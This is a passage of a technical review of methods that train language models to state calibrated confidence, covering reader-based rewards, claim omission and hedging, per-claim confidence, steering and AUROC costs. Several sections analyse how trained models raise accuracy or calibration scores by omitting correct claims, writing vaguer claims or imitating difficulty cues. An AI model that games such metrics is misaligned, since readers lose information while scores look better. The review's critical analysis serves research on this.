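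The evidence for the metacognitive part of the explanation is less direct. The multiplier is between 1.75 and 2 unless the model's prediction is off by more than 0.5, so the method also gives faithful responses nearly double weight when the prediction is fairly inaccurate. Some of the gain over standard reinforcement learning may come from this extra weight. Liu and colleagues do report that the models' predictions of their own faithfulness improved during training.

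For Llama, standard reinforcement learning had the better Brier score, 0.20 against 0.26. The resulting model's intrinsic confidence predicted more accurately whether its answers were correct, although its stated confidence reflected that intrinsic confidence less faithfully. A reader who wanted to know which answers to check might therefore be no better off with the more faithful model.

A second language model then converts the percentages into hedges and adds them to the text. This step lowered average faithfulness slightly for Llama, from 0.84 to 0.82, and did not change it for Qwen. It also lets a developer adapt the hedging style to a different audience without repeating the reinforcement learning.

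The choice of training questions mattered as much as the reward. Before training, Liu and colleagues had each model rate how well its hedges matched its confidence on many questions, and kept the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. With these questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 57%. With randomly chosen questions, it fell to 23%, although faithfulness still reached 0.76. The Brier score with random questions was 0.18, slightly better than with the selected ones, because a model that is usually wrong can score well by being consistently unsure.

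## Training for long answers with many claims

A short answer usually contains one claim, so one percentage is enough to express the model's confidence. A paragraph about a racing-car designer might include his profession, the teams he worked for, and his place and year of birth. If the model is almost certain of his profession but guessing his year of birth, a single percentage for the paragraph would give the reader little information about how reliable either claim is.

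Even one sentence can be too much for a single confidence score to cover. "He was born in South Africa in 1949" contains two claims. If the country is 90% likely to be right, the year is 20% likely to be right, and the two are independent, the whole sentence is 18% likely to be right. A reader who saw only "18%" would doubt the country as well.

In a long answer, the model also selects which claims to make. A model asked for a birthday must give a date or abstain, but one writing a biography can give only the decade or leave the birthday out. Researchers usually score a long text by its claim accuracy, the share of its claims that are correct, so a model can raise its score by making fewer claims. For example, a text with 20 correct claims and 10 wrong ones has a claim accuracy of 67%. Cutting it to eight correct claims and two wrong ones raises the figure to 80%, but the reader loses 12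 correct claims.

### Calibration through a reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a text by the predictions that people make after reading it. Their definition has five parts:

- q is a request, such as "Write a paragraph about Rory Byrne".
- z is the text that the model writes.
- x is a question that the reader faces later, such as "In what year was Byrne born?"
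- y is the right answer to that question.
- f(x, z) is the reader's forecast, which gives a probability to each possible answer.

In the version that they use for testing, the model is calibrated for this reader if, for every β between 0 and 1,

P(the reader's top answer is right, given that the reader gives it probability β) = β

This is the exact form of the reader-based target introduced earlier. A stricter version applies to the whole forecast. Whenever a reader gives 60% to one year and 40% to another, the first year should be correct in 60% of such cases and the second in 40%.

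This definition avoids having to decide how confident a paragraph is as a whole. It also connects calibration to decisions, through a 2021 proof by Zhao and colleagues. For example, a reader might lose 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.3 points for saying "I don't know". If her forecasts are calibrated, her best policy is to answer whenever she forecasts more than a 70% chance that her top answer is right, and she can work out her average loss in advance. If they are miscalibrated, that policy may not be best and her estimate of the loss may be wrong.

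### Turning eight drafts into one paragraph

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. They first had another model turn questions from TriviaQA into requests for a paragraph. For each of 10,000 requests, they sampled eight paragraphs. Claude 2, a larger model from Anthropic, then summarised the eight into one, with a confidence statement for each claim based on how many of the eight contained it. If *Treasure Island* appeared as the title of a book in six of the eight paragraphs, the summary might include "I estimate a 75% chance that it is *Treasure Island*".

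Fine-tuning on these summaries taught the model to write a hedged paragraph in a single attempt. At this point, the confidence statements reflected only agreement among the drafts. The second stage, reinforcement learning, introduced the correct answers into training.

### A reward based on what the reader learns

Asking people to read every paragraph during training would have been far too slow, so Band and colleagues built a surrogate reader from two small models. One lists every answer to the question that it finds in the paragraph. The other gives each of those answers a probability, going by the wording. They trained both to imitate Claude's forecasts on 20,000 questions. The reward is then

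reward = ln f(y) − λ × |1 − sum of the probabilities of all listed answers|

Here f(y) is the probability that the surrogate reader assigns to the right answer, with a minimum of 0.0001, and λ is 5. The full objective also includes a constant and a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule. The second term is needed because the surrogate reader scores each answer separately, so its probabilities would not otherwise have to add up to 100%.

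Take the three birthdays from earlier, and suppose that 15 June has a 60% chance of being right, 3 July 25% and 1 January 15%. Three paragraphs would earn these average rewards:

- Giving the true chances: 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.15 × ln 0.15 ≈ −0.94
- Giving 15 June as certain: 0.6 × ln 1 + 0.4 × ln 0.0001 ≈ −3.68
- Giving each date a 90% chance: ln 0.9 − 5 × |1 − 2.7| ≈ −8.61

Without the second term, the last paragraph would score about −0.11, higher than the honest one. Any λ above 1 prevents this, because inflating the total probability to Z raises the logarithm by at most ln Z, which is always less than the penalty λ(Z − 1).

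With this reward, a model also can't score well by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. The reward depends on the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer, so a paragraph that never mentions that answer gets the lowest possible score.

### Results for Llama 2 7B

The comparison model started from the same base model and trained on the same questions, but its reward depended only on whether the paragraph gave the right answer. Neither model had trained on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

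| | TriviaQA, simulated readers: accuracy | ECE | TriviaQA, human readers: accuracy | ECE | SciQ, simulated readers: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness only | 63.3% | 0.37 | 59.6% | 0.40 | 56.1% | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuned on summaries | 61.0% | 0.17 | 57.4% | 0.16 | 54.9% | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned, then reader-based reward | 64.7% | 0.11 | 60.1% | 0.12 | 56.9% | 0.21 |

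Accuracy here is the share of questions for which the reader's top answer was right. The reader-based reward changed accuracy little compared with training for correctness, but it reduced calibration error by more than two thirds on TriviaQA and by about half on SciQ.

Some of that reduction was easy to achieve. The comparison model wrote without hedges, and Band and colleagues assigned its answers 100% confidence in the simulated tests, so its calibration error was 100% minus its accuracy. Assigning 63% confidence to every answer would have removed almost all of this error on TriviaQA. Their charts provide better evidence, since the trained model's confidence covered a wide range and accuracy rose with it.

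The human readers were unusually careful. Of 117 crowdworkers who took a first test, 32 passed, and the 15 who did best on a second test rated the paragraphs. The researchers later removed five of them because their ratings no longer agreed well with Claude's, which must have brought the human results closer to the simulated ones. The researchers also told the readers to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. The results therefore show that attentive people can extract the model's percentages from a paragraph, but ordinary readers may do worse.

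### More accurate because less precise

In a harder test, Band and colleagues asked the same models to write biographies of 500 people, a task none of the models had been trained on. The researchers used Claude to split each biography into claims, discard the subjective ones and check the rest against Wikipedia.

| | Claim accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness only | 39.9% | 0.60 |
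| Fine-tuned on summaries | 44.5% | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned, then reader-based reward | 46.8% | 0.27 |

The second row is surprising. The model fine-tuned on summaries had been less accurate than the comparison model on trivia, but its biographies were almost five points more accurate. Band and colleagues attribute this to a higher proportion of claims that were less precise but still correct.

Their example is Rory Byrne, a Formula One designer born in 1944. The comparison model wrote that he was born in 1949. Suppose a model gives 1949 a 20% chance and the other years of the 1940s a combined 50%. Writing "born in the 1940s" instead of "born in 1949" would then raise the chance of being right from 20% to 70% without adding to the model's knowledge. In a biography with ten claims, four of them correct, this change would raise claim accuracy from 40% to 50%.

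Some of the trained model's paragraphs contain claims so general that they are hard to get wrong. When asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, the model first wrote that he had "at least one significant invention related to guns", which was already clear from the request. It then assigned a 25% probability to the right answer, the silencer.

A result for GPT-4 fits the same explanation. Instructing it to indicate its uncertainty, without any training, raised its claim accuracy on biographies from 71.8% to 76.0%. The same instruction left accuracy at about 78% on TriviaQA, where the question determines what the answer has to contain. An instruction can't add facts to a model, so the gain on biographies probably came from changes in what GPT-4 claimed and how precisely.

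The reward may allow vague writing. A paragraph that gives only the decade scores badly if the question asks for the year, because the reader has to spread the probability over ten years. But the reward for each training paragraph depended on a single question, so vagueness elsewhere in the paragraph didn't lower it. Scoring each paragraph on several questions, including some about small details, would be an obvious remedy.

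Without the number of correct claims in each biography, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from vagueness and how much from leaving claims out.

### Replacing doubtful claims

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does report such counts. Its method replaces a doubtful claim with a statement of uncertainty. For example, "She was born on August 15, 1974" becomes "I am not sure when she was born". The new sentence contains no date, so it works as an abstention on that one claim.

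To build the training examples, GPT-4o splits a model's response into claims, checks them against Wikipedia or Google results, and rewrites some of the wrong ones. The developer sets the share α of the finished text that should express uncertainty. The number of wrong claims to rewrite is

the smaller of α/(1 − α) × correct claims, and all the wrong claims

The finished example contains the correct claims and the rewritten ones, but no other wrong claims. The biographies that Mistral-7B wrote before training had 17.7 correct claims and 27.9 wrong ones on average. With α at 20%, the correct claims in such a biography would stay, about 4.4 wrong ones would be rewritten as statements of uncertainty, and the other 23.5 would be dropped. Examples like this mostly teach the model to leave claims out, although the stated aim is to teach it to express uncertainty.

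After fine-tuning on these examples, Yang and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO) to teach the model which claims to express uncertainty about. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The best response expresses uncertainty about wrong claims. The original response ranks second, and the worst response expresses uncertainty about correct claims while leaving the wrong ones unchanged.

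These are the average counts per response for Mistral-7B before training and after both stages. LongFact has detailed questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu has questions about things people have discussed with chatbots.

| | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Statements of uncertainty | Claim accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before | 17.7 | 27.9 | – | 38.8% |
| Biographies, after | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 65.4% |
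| LongFact, before | 28.4 | 4.6 | – | 86.2% |
| LongFact, after | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 91.3% |
| WildHallu, before | 20.8 | 8.3 | – | 71.5% |
| WildHallu, after | 18.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 84.4% |

Claim accuracy rose on all three datasets, but the loss of correct claims varied a great deal. In the biographies, the model made 21 fewer wrong claims and five fewer correct ones, which most readers would accept. On LongFact, it lost more than two and a half correct claims for every wrong one it removed. The LongFact responses contained 23% fewer correct claims, although Yang and colleagues say that the responses stay comprehensive. Responses on LongFact and WildHallu did stay about as long or get longer.

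Llama 3 8B lost even more correct claims. Its claim accuracy on biographies rose from 51.9% to 71.4% while wrong claims fell from 20.4 to 4.8, which implies that correct claims fell from about 22 to 12. On LongFact, the same calculation gives a fall from about 44 to 25.

Just telling the model to express uncertainty can lose even more correct claims. On LongFact, this instruction reduced Mistral's wrong claims to 1.9 per response, slightly fewer than after training. But its claim accuracy of 88.5% implies only about 14 correct claims per response, compared with 21.8 after training.

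To check whether the admissions of ignorance were justified, the researchers turned each one into a short question and asked the model. In Mistral's biographies, 81% of the admissions were specific and concerned facts the model got wrong when asked directly. On LongFact, 55% were, and the rest were either vague or about facts the model could have given.

Training made the models' admissions of uncertainty more specific. Models that were only instructed to express uncertainty tended to write that they had no detailed information about someone's early life, while trained models tended to write that they weren't sure when the person was born. The more specific admission is more useful because the reader knows exactly what to look up.

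### Fixing what the answer has to cover

Counting correct claims still leaves a problem, because two models can write about different things. One might describe the plot of *The Godfather* and another its awards, and these claims may not be equally difficult. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that specifies what to cover. A typical request asks the model to introduce the film, including its director, producer, cast, release date, running time, language and awards. There are about 4,000 such requests, on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each requested detail also has its own short question and reference answer.

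The researchers first ask the model each short question five times. If it is right at least once, they treat the fact as known. In the long answer, they measure the share of known facts that the model states correctly and the share of unknown facts about which it expresses uncertainty. A model can't improve either share by leaving facts out.

Ten models with no special training for the task were told to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. GPT-4 stated 87% of its known facts correctly but expressed uncertainty about only 6% of its unknown ones, the highest share of the ten. Of the items it stated as fact, 77% were right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated 96% of its known facts correctly and expressed uncertainty about 1% of its unknown ones, and 75% of the items it stated as fact were right. These models are old now, so the figures are most useful as a baseline for training methods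 from the same period.

Training improved the model's expression of uncertainty more than better prompts did. The improvement from training on long answers carried over to short ones, but not the other way around.

This definition of "known" is generous. A model that gets a fact right only 20% of the time still has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of getting it right at least once in five tries. The benchmark would usually count expressing uncertainty about that fact as a mistake, although most people would want the warning.

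### A confidence for every claim

In these two studies, a model either expresses uncertainty or doesn't, with no degrees in between. A model can instead attach a percentage to each part of its text. Metacognitive feedback, described earlier, does this for each sentence, while CURE, the method in *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), does it for each claim.

A CURE model first reasons about the request and then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. It drops every claim whose confidence is below a threshold (0.8 in the main experiments) and writes the final answer from the rest, showing the confidence after each claim.

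The training has three stages:

1. Fine-tuning and a first round of reinforcement learning teach the model to list claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.
2. DPO improves the confidence. Both responses in a pair contain the same claims, but the better one has high confidence in the correct claims and low confidence in the wrong ones.
3. A second round of reinforcement learning improves the claims. Its updates skip the words and numbers that express confidence, so as not to undo the second stage.

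In the third stage, the reward for each claim is 1 − ε if it is right and −ε if it is wrong. With ε at 0.6, those rewards are 0.4 and −0.6. The expected reward for a claim with probability p of being right is then p − 0.6, so the model should include it only if p is above 0.6. This is Kalai and colleagues' penalised quiz with a 60% threshold, applied to every claim in the text.

The rule also rewards replacing an uncertain, precise claim with a vaguer one. One worked example in the training prompt concerns the deaths of strikers in Chicago in 1886. It gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. If those confidences are accurate, the precise claim would lower the score by 0.2 on average and the vague one would raise it by 0.35. The example's final answer keeps only the vague claim. An obvious fact also adds almost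 the full 0.4, so the model can raise its score by adding safe claims, as long as they are relevant.

Liu and Wang trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way. Its claim accuracy rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. The confidence figures improved less consistently. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67 on LongFact, but on biographies it fell from 0.69 to 0.68, and the calibration error grew from 0.12 to 0.19. Every claim in the final text carries a confidence of at least 80%, but only 66% of the claims in the biographies are correct, so readers would trust them too much.

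Most of the improvement on biographies came in the second stage, when claim accuracy rose from 49.2% to 64.7%. Liu and Wang suggest that better confidence estimates help the model write more accurate claims. But the two responses in each training pair contained the same claims, so a simpler explanation is that the threshold became better at removing wrong ones.

To find out how much useful content the filter removes, the researchers measured recall, the share of a set of reference claims that the answer covers, on a separate benchmark, FactRBench. They describe CURE's recall as competitive with the original model's, and raising the threshold lowers recall but improves accuracy. This is reassuring for general questions but weaker evidence about biographies, where the model had far more doubtful claims to drop. Recall also doesn't measure the number of correct claims in each text.

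They also tried training the claims and the confidence together by adding a Brier term to the reward. About 95% of the confidence figures were then above 0.9, and AUROC on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce errors, was at most 0.62, compared with 0.67 for CURE. This is partly because the sampled responses contain different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflect which claims are right. The combined reward is also flawed because, with ε at 0.6, an honestly rated claim with probability p of being true earns p² + 0.4 on average, which is positive even when the claim is certainly false. This particular mixture works badly, but one that penalised doubtful claims might do better.

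### Whether to hedge, generalise or omit

A developer has to decide what the model should do with a claim it doubts. Take the biography of Byrne again, with ten claims, of which four are right and "born in 1949" is one of the six wrong ones:

| Treatment of the year | Correct claims | Claim accuracy | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Born in 1949" | 4 of 10 | 40% | Any warning |
| "Possibly born in 1949" | 4 of 10 | 40% | Time spent checking |
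| "Born in the 1940s" | 5 of 10 | 50% | The year |
| "I'm not sure when he was born" | 4 of 9 | 44% | The model's best guess |
| Nothing | 4 of 9 | 44% | The guess, and any sign that something is missing |

A developer who judges a model by claim accuracy has no reason to choose hedging over other ways of handling an uncertain claim. Yet only hedging gives the reader both the guess and a warning, which suits readers who can check the claim or need a starting point for a search. Too much hedging makes a text worse, however. In ratings collected by Yang and colleagues, people found responses most helpful when 20% of the text expressed uncertainty, and less helpful and less fluent at 60%.

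Generalising works well when the reader doesn't need the detail. "The 1940s" is enough for a rough idea of Byrne's career, but not for filling in a form that asks for the year. Readers can also easily overlook the missing detail, since a vague sentence reads like a complete answer.

Leaving out uncertain claims produces the cleanest text but carries the greatest risk. If a model is 60% sure that two medicines interact dangerously, a threshold of 80% removes the warning, and the patient has no reason to ask about it. A developer could set a lower threshold for claims that would be harmful to leave out, or have the model list the subjects it omitted.

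A model can also combine the treatments, as in "Born in the 1940s, possibly in 1949." This takes a few more words but gives the reader a claim that is probably right and a guess to check.

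## Checking whether the hedges carry information

Almost any set of confidence figures can pass a calibration test after some adjustment. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and someone replaces its stated confidence with random numbers. Answers with high numbers would be right no more often than answers with low ones, so isotonic regression, the curve-fitting method that corrected Gemini's ratings, would map every number to about 60%. The calibration error would be close to zero, but a reader could learn only the model's average accuracy from the figures.

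A reliability diagram reveals this if it also shows how many answers fall at each level of confidence. The diagram plots accuracy against stated confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The adjusted random numbers would give a single point on the diagonal, at 60%. The unadjusted ones would spread across the whole scale but form a flat line. If the points lie along the diagonal and the answers are spread across different confidence levels, the stated confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

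The confidence that models state often varies little. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on an authorship task and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V4's ratings averaged 88, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o used more of the scale but tended to be more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

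A model trained to express confidence can still give many of its answers the same confidence value. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with several forms of reinforcement learning, including DCPO, which rewards the answer and the confidence separately. On programming problems, half of the DCPO model's answers had its highest confidence value, so a user could not have used those values to pick out the safest 20%.

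### The cost of discarding doubtful answers

Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In a 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, the average was 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, but it came from disagreement among sampled answers, not from anything the models wrote about their confidence. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. These models are old now.

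The 52% loss of right answers described earlier came from a simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71. Yona and colleagues built the simulation in four steps:

1. They created 25,000 imaginary answers, 25% of them wrong.
2. They gave each answer a random score between 0 and 1. Scores for right answers came from a distribution that favours high values, Beta(1.8, 1), and scores for wrong answers from one that favours low values, Beta(1, 1.3). They chose these to resemble published results for real models.
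3. They calibrated the scores with isotonic regression.
4. They withheld all answers below a threshold, raised the threshold step by step, and recorded how many right and wrong answers remained.

Cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions requires withholding four fifths of the wrong answers. With these distributions, the share of wrong answers above a threshold t is (1 − t)^1.3, which equals 0.2 at t ≈ 0.71. The share of right answers below the threshold, which are also withheld, is t^1.8, or about 54%. The simulated run gave 52%.

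Of every 100 questions, the model now answers 36 correctly and 5 wrongly and leaves 59 unanswered, so 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. Reducing that to 5% would take a threshold of about 0.985, which would withhold about 97% of the right answers. The 97% figure is sensitive to the shape the simulation assumes for the two distributions near 1.

The 52% doesn't depend on calibration. Isotonic regression changes the figures but keeps the answers in the same order, so a developer can't reduce the loss by recalibrating.

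AUROC doesn't settle the cost either. Imagine two other signals for a model that is right 75% of the time. One gives zero confidence to 42% of the wrong answers and the same middling confidence to everything else. The other gives full confidence to 42% of the right answers and the same middling confidence to everything else. Both have an AUROC of 0.42 + 0.58 ÷ 2 = 0.71. If the model withholds tied answers at random, these are the shares of right answers lost:

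| Signal (AUROC 0.71) | Errors cut to 15% of questions | Errors cut to 5% | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out some wrong answers | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Picks out some right answers | 23% | 46% | 58% |
| The simulation | 13% | 52% | nearly 100% |

The first signal is better for removing the worst mistakes, and the second is better for finding a few answers to trust outright. This is a good reason to publish the whole curve of right answers against errors, as Yona and colleagues advise. The curve also shows whether training improved the signal or only made the model more cautious. A model that only abstains more often moves along its old curve, while a model with a better signal keeps more right answers at the same error rate.

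The simulation treats a withheld answer as worthless. A model that hedges still gives the answer, so for hedging, the same curve measures how much checking the reader has to do. To leave only five errors unhedged in 100 answers, this model would have to hedge 59 answers, including 39 correct ones. According to Yona and colleagues, the share of correct answers lost falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, far above anything they found for questions that depend on knowledge.

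### Better signals than the stated one

Researchers can often get a better estimate of how likely a model's answer is to be right than the one the model writes down. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The spread of probability over possible next words separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than these percentages do.

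Fan and colleagues found useful information at the very point where a model writes its confidence. Suppose it writes "0.9" but had a 60% chance of writing 0.9 and a 40% chance of writing 0.7. The average, 0.82, keeps information that the written figure loses. They calculated this kind of average for the same models and compared its AUROC with that of the written figure:

| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: written figure | Average | Programming: written figure | Average |
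|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Trained for correctness only | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Trained with RLCR | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The advantage is large before training and nearly disappears with RLCR, which rewards calibrated confidence. So training can put most of this information into the text, at least in mathematics and programming. The paper's own method goes further by directly training the relative probability of two reserved tokens, without having the model write a figure, and it reached 0.93 in mathematics in one run. It is unclear whether anything similar is possible for factual questions, since a model can check a calculation but often can't check a fact such as a birthday.

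Fine-tuning on graded answers also helps. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained six Llama 2 and Mistral models to predict whether a given answer was right. They report that 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the usual alternatives. On open-ended questions, the weakest fine-tuned model did better than the best prompted one. A small classifier using the unchanged models' internal activity worked well for multiple choice, but open-ended questions required fine-tuning the model itself. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning which answers tend to be wrong, rather than from expressing information already in the model.

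Other results show little hidden knowledge. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for the probabilities of the answer's words. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe of the model's internal activity had an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for calibrated answer probabilities.

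The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Training can make stated confidence about as informative as the better internal signals, and many models have plenty of room to improve. But the range of 0.70 to 0.85 already includes some of those signals, so even a model that expressed them perfectly would still hedge many right answers.

### Untrained hedging in five recent models

Models start this training from a low baseline. In the study of unprompted hedging described earlier, Sadi and colleagues registered their hypotheses before scoring any responses. They tested Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on 142 questions. Of these, 78 covered general knowledge and geography, and 64 covered medicine, law and popular misconceptions.

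With the main referent removed, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of these questions and guessed on the rest. The guesses were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC was only 0.56. Gemma 4 did best, with 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nemotron did worst, with 82.5%. On the complete questions alone, the models hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers and 8.2% of their right ones, which implies an AUROC of about 0.57, so the missing referents don't explain the weak result.

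Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges did carry information. But the models hedged too rarely for this to help much. Discarding every hedged answer would have lowered the share of wrong answers from about 44% to 40%, and would also have removed 11% of the right ones.

The setup may have made the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. The instructions asked for concise answers, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The scoring was also strict, counting "I think" and "might" as hedges but putting "likely" in the same middle category as a plain statement. The two raters at first agreed only moderately about how uncertain the answers sounded, but agreed fully after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers. All five models have open weights, so closed models may behave differently.

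### Sensing uncertainty or imitating it

After training, a model may score much better without having learned to detect its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues warn that it could instead learn a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.

Suppose a model answers one question about each of 100 famous people and 100 obscure ones, and gets 90 right for the famous people and 30 right for the obscure ones. It labels every answer about a famous person "90% sure" and every answer about an obscure person "30% sure". Its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.81, near the top of the range for real methods. Within each group, however, every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The labels help a reader who doesn't know which people are obscure, but they don't show which 30 of the answers about obscure people are right.

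Untrained models seem to do something similar. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models about 200 subjects from PopQA, the 100 with the most Wikipedia page views and the 100 with the fewest. The models tended to rate their confidence at 5 out of 5 for the famous subjects and 3 for the obscure ones. Among the obscure ones, confidence was unrelated to page views, perhaps because these subjects were similarly obscure. Its correlation with whether the model had known the fact was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The models gave their ratings after seeing a document with a false answer, so the ratings may partly reflect how convincing the document was.

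#### New subjects

The easiest check is to test a model on subjects it wasn't trained on. Fan and colleagues trained a model with RLCR on mathematics and tested it on programming. It ranked its answers by confidence almost as well as a model trained on programming, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.82. But its calibration error was 0.23 instead of 0.08, so its confidence levels needed adjusting.

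A result like this shows that the model didn't merely memorise which topics are difficult. It could still be following a general rule, such as hedging when a name is rare, which would work for rivers and films as well as for people. A developer can make the test stricter by calculating AUROC separately for questions about equally famous subjects, or by comparing the model with a simple predictor that uses only page views and question length. If the model does no better than that predictor, there is little reason to think it senses whether it knows the answer.

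#### Another model's answers

If a model's confidence reflects its own state, it should predict that model's errors better than it predicts another model's errors. A developer can test this by scoring the confidence that model A states for each question against model A's answers, and then against model B's. Equally good scores would suggest that the confidence mostly reflects how hard the question is.

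Most comparisons of this kind have found little advantage for self-prediction. Kapoor and colleagues report that capable models readily learn to estimate whether other models' answers are correct without access to those models' internal activity. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent benefit when models predicted their own correctness. In a related test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behaviour or each other's, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself.

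But these comparisons may not be sensitive enough. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) points out that models tend to make the same mistakes. Pairs of its three main models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe that detects Gemma's errors will therefore detect most of Llama's too.

The probes were trained on all the questions but tested only on those where two models disagreed. On factual questions, probes of a model's own activity now did slightly better than probes of another model's. In a version with a larger fourth model, the advantage on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over the network's layers. There was no advantage in mathematics. This makes sense if models can recall different facts but have difficulty with mostly the same math problems.

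Ashuach and colleagues tested probes, so their result shows that some private information exists, but not that any hedge expresses it. A model that fails the test may still be useful, because a warning that a question is hard helps the reader whatever its source, but the model can't warn about mistakes that only it makes.

#### Changes to internal activity

Both of those tests look for correlations, but researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see whether its stated confidence changes. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, disrupted this activity at different points in the text and swapped it between points. They found that a representation of confidence forms next to the answer, before the model writes its confidence figure. The figure draws on this earlier representation and contains more information than the probabilities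 of the answer's words.

Those experiments don't establish what the representation encodes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A model could be reporting a real internal state, such as readiness to answer, that is only weakly related to whether its answer is correct.

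*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changed the hedging itself. For each question, it measured verbal uncertainty, which is how doubtful the model's answers sounded, as rated by a second language model. It also measured semantic uncertainty, the entropy of repeated answers after grouping them by meaning, which is high when the answers disagree. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA.

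They then averaged the model's internal activity over the questions it answered most doubtfully and subtracted the average for those it answered most confidently. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activity made its answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more confident. A direction computed from TriviaQA also worked on two other datasets.

For answers that a detector flagged as likely errors, they added the direction with a strength of

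semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty

with a minimum of zero and an upper limit. The model's weights stayed the same. These are the averages over three sets of factual questions, as percentages of all questions:

| | Confident errors: before | After | All errors: after | Right answers: before | After | Refusals: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 19.1 | 27.9 |
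| Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 35.4 | 45.3 | 43.4 | 7.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 35.7 | 34.9 | 16.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 64.1 | 62.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |

Before the change, the model stated nearly all its errors confidently. Confident errors then fell by about 12 percentage points on average, or 30% in relative terms. A little over half of that drop came from questions the model now refused to answer, and the rest from errors it still made but hedged. Correct answers fell by one or two points, mostly because the model refused some questions it had previously got right.

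Random changes to the model also produced part of this effect. When Ji and colleagues added random changes of the same size to Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real direction. The real direction did much better on the other two datasets. On NQ-Open, confident errors fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random changes and to 26.2% with the real direction.

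The experiment shows that a model's tone can be adjusted largely separately from its knowledge. This makes the worry about imitation more serious, because training could also change the tone without connecting it to what the model knows. The experiment doesn't show that the model can sense its own uncertainty, because the researchers measured the uncertainty from outside and chose how strongly to adjust the tone.

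A more direct test would change what the model knows without training it to hedge differently. A developer could take a model trained to hedge and teach it one fact about an obscure person, using ordinary documents rather than example answers, which could also teach it not to hedge. If the model's hedges reflect its uncertainty, it should stop hedging about that fact but keep hedging about other facts it doesn't know, including facts about the same person. A model that only follows a rule about rare names would still hedge about the fact it was taught.

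## Checking whether factual accuracy changed

A model can learn to hedge well and still make as many false claims as before. To check whether accuracy changed, a developer has to count right and wrong answers separately from hedges, and compare the counts before and after training.

### One hundred questions, three results

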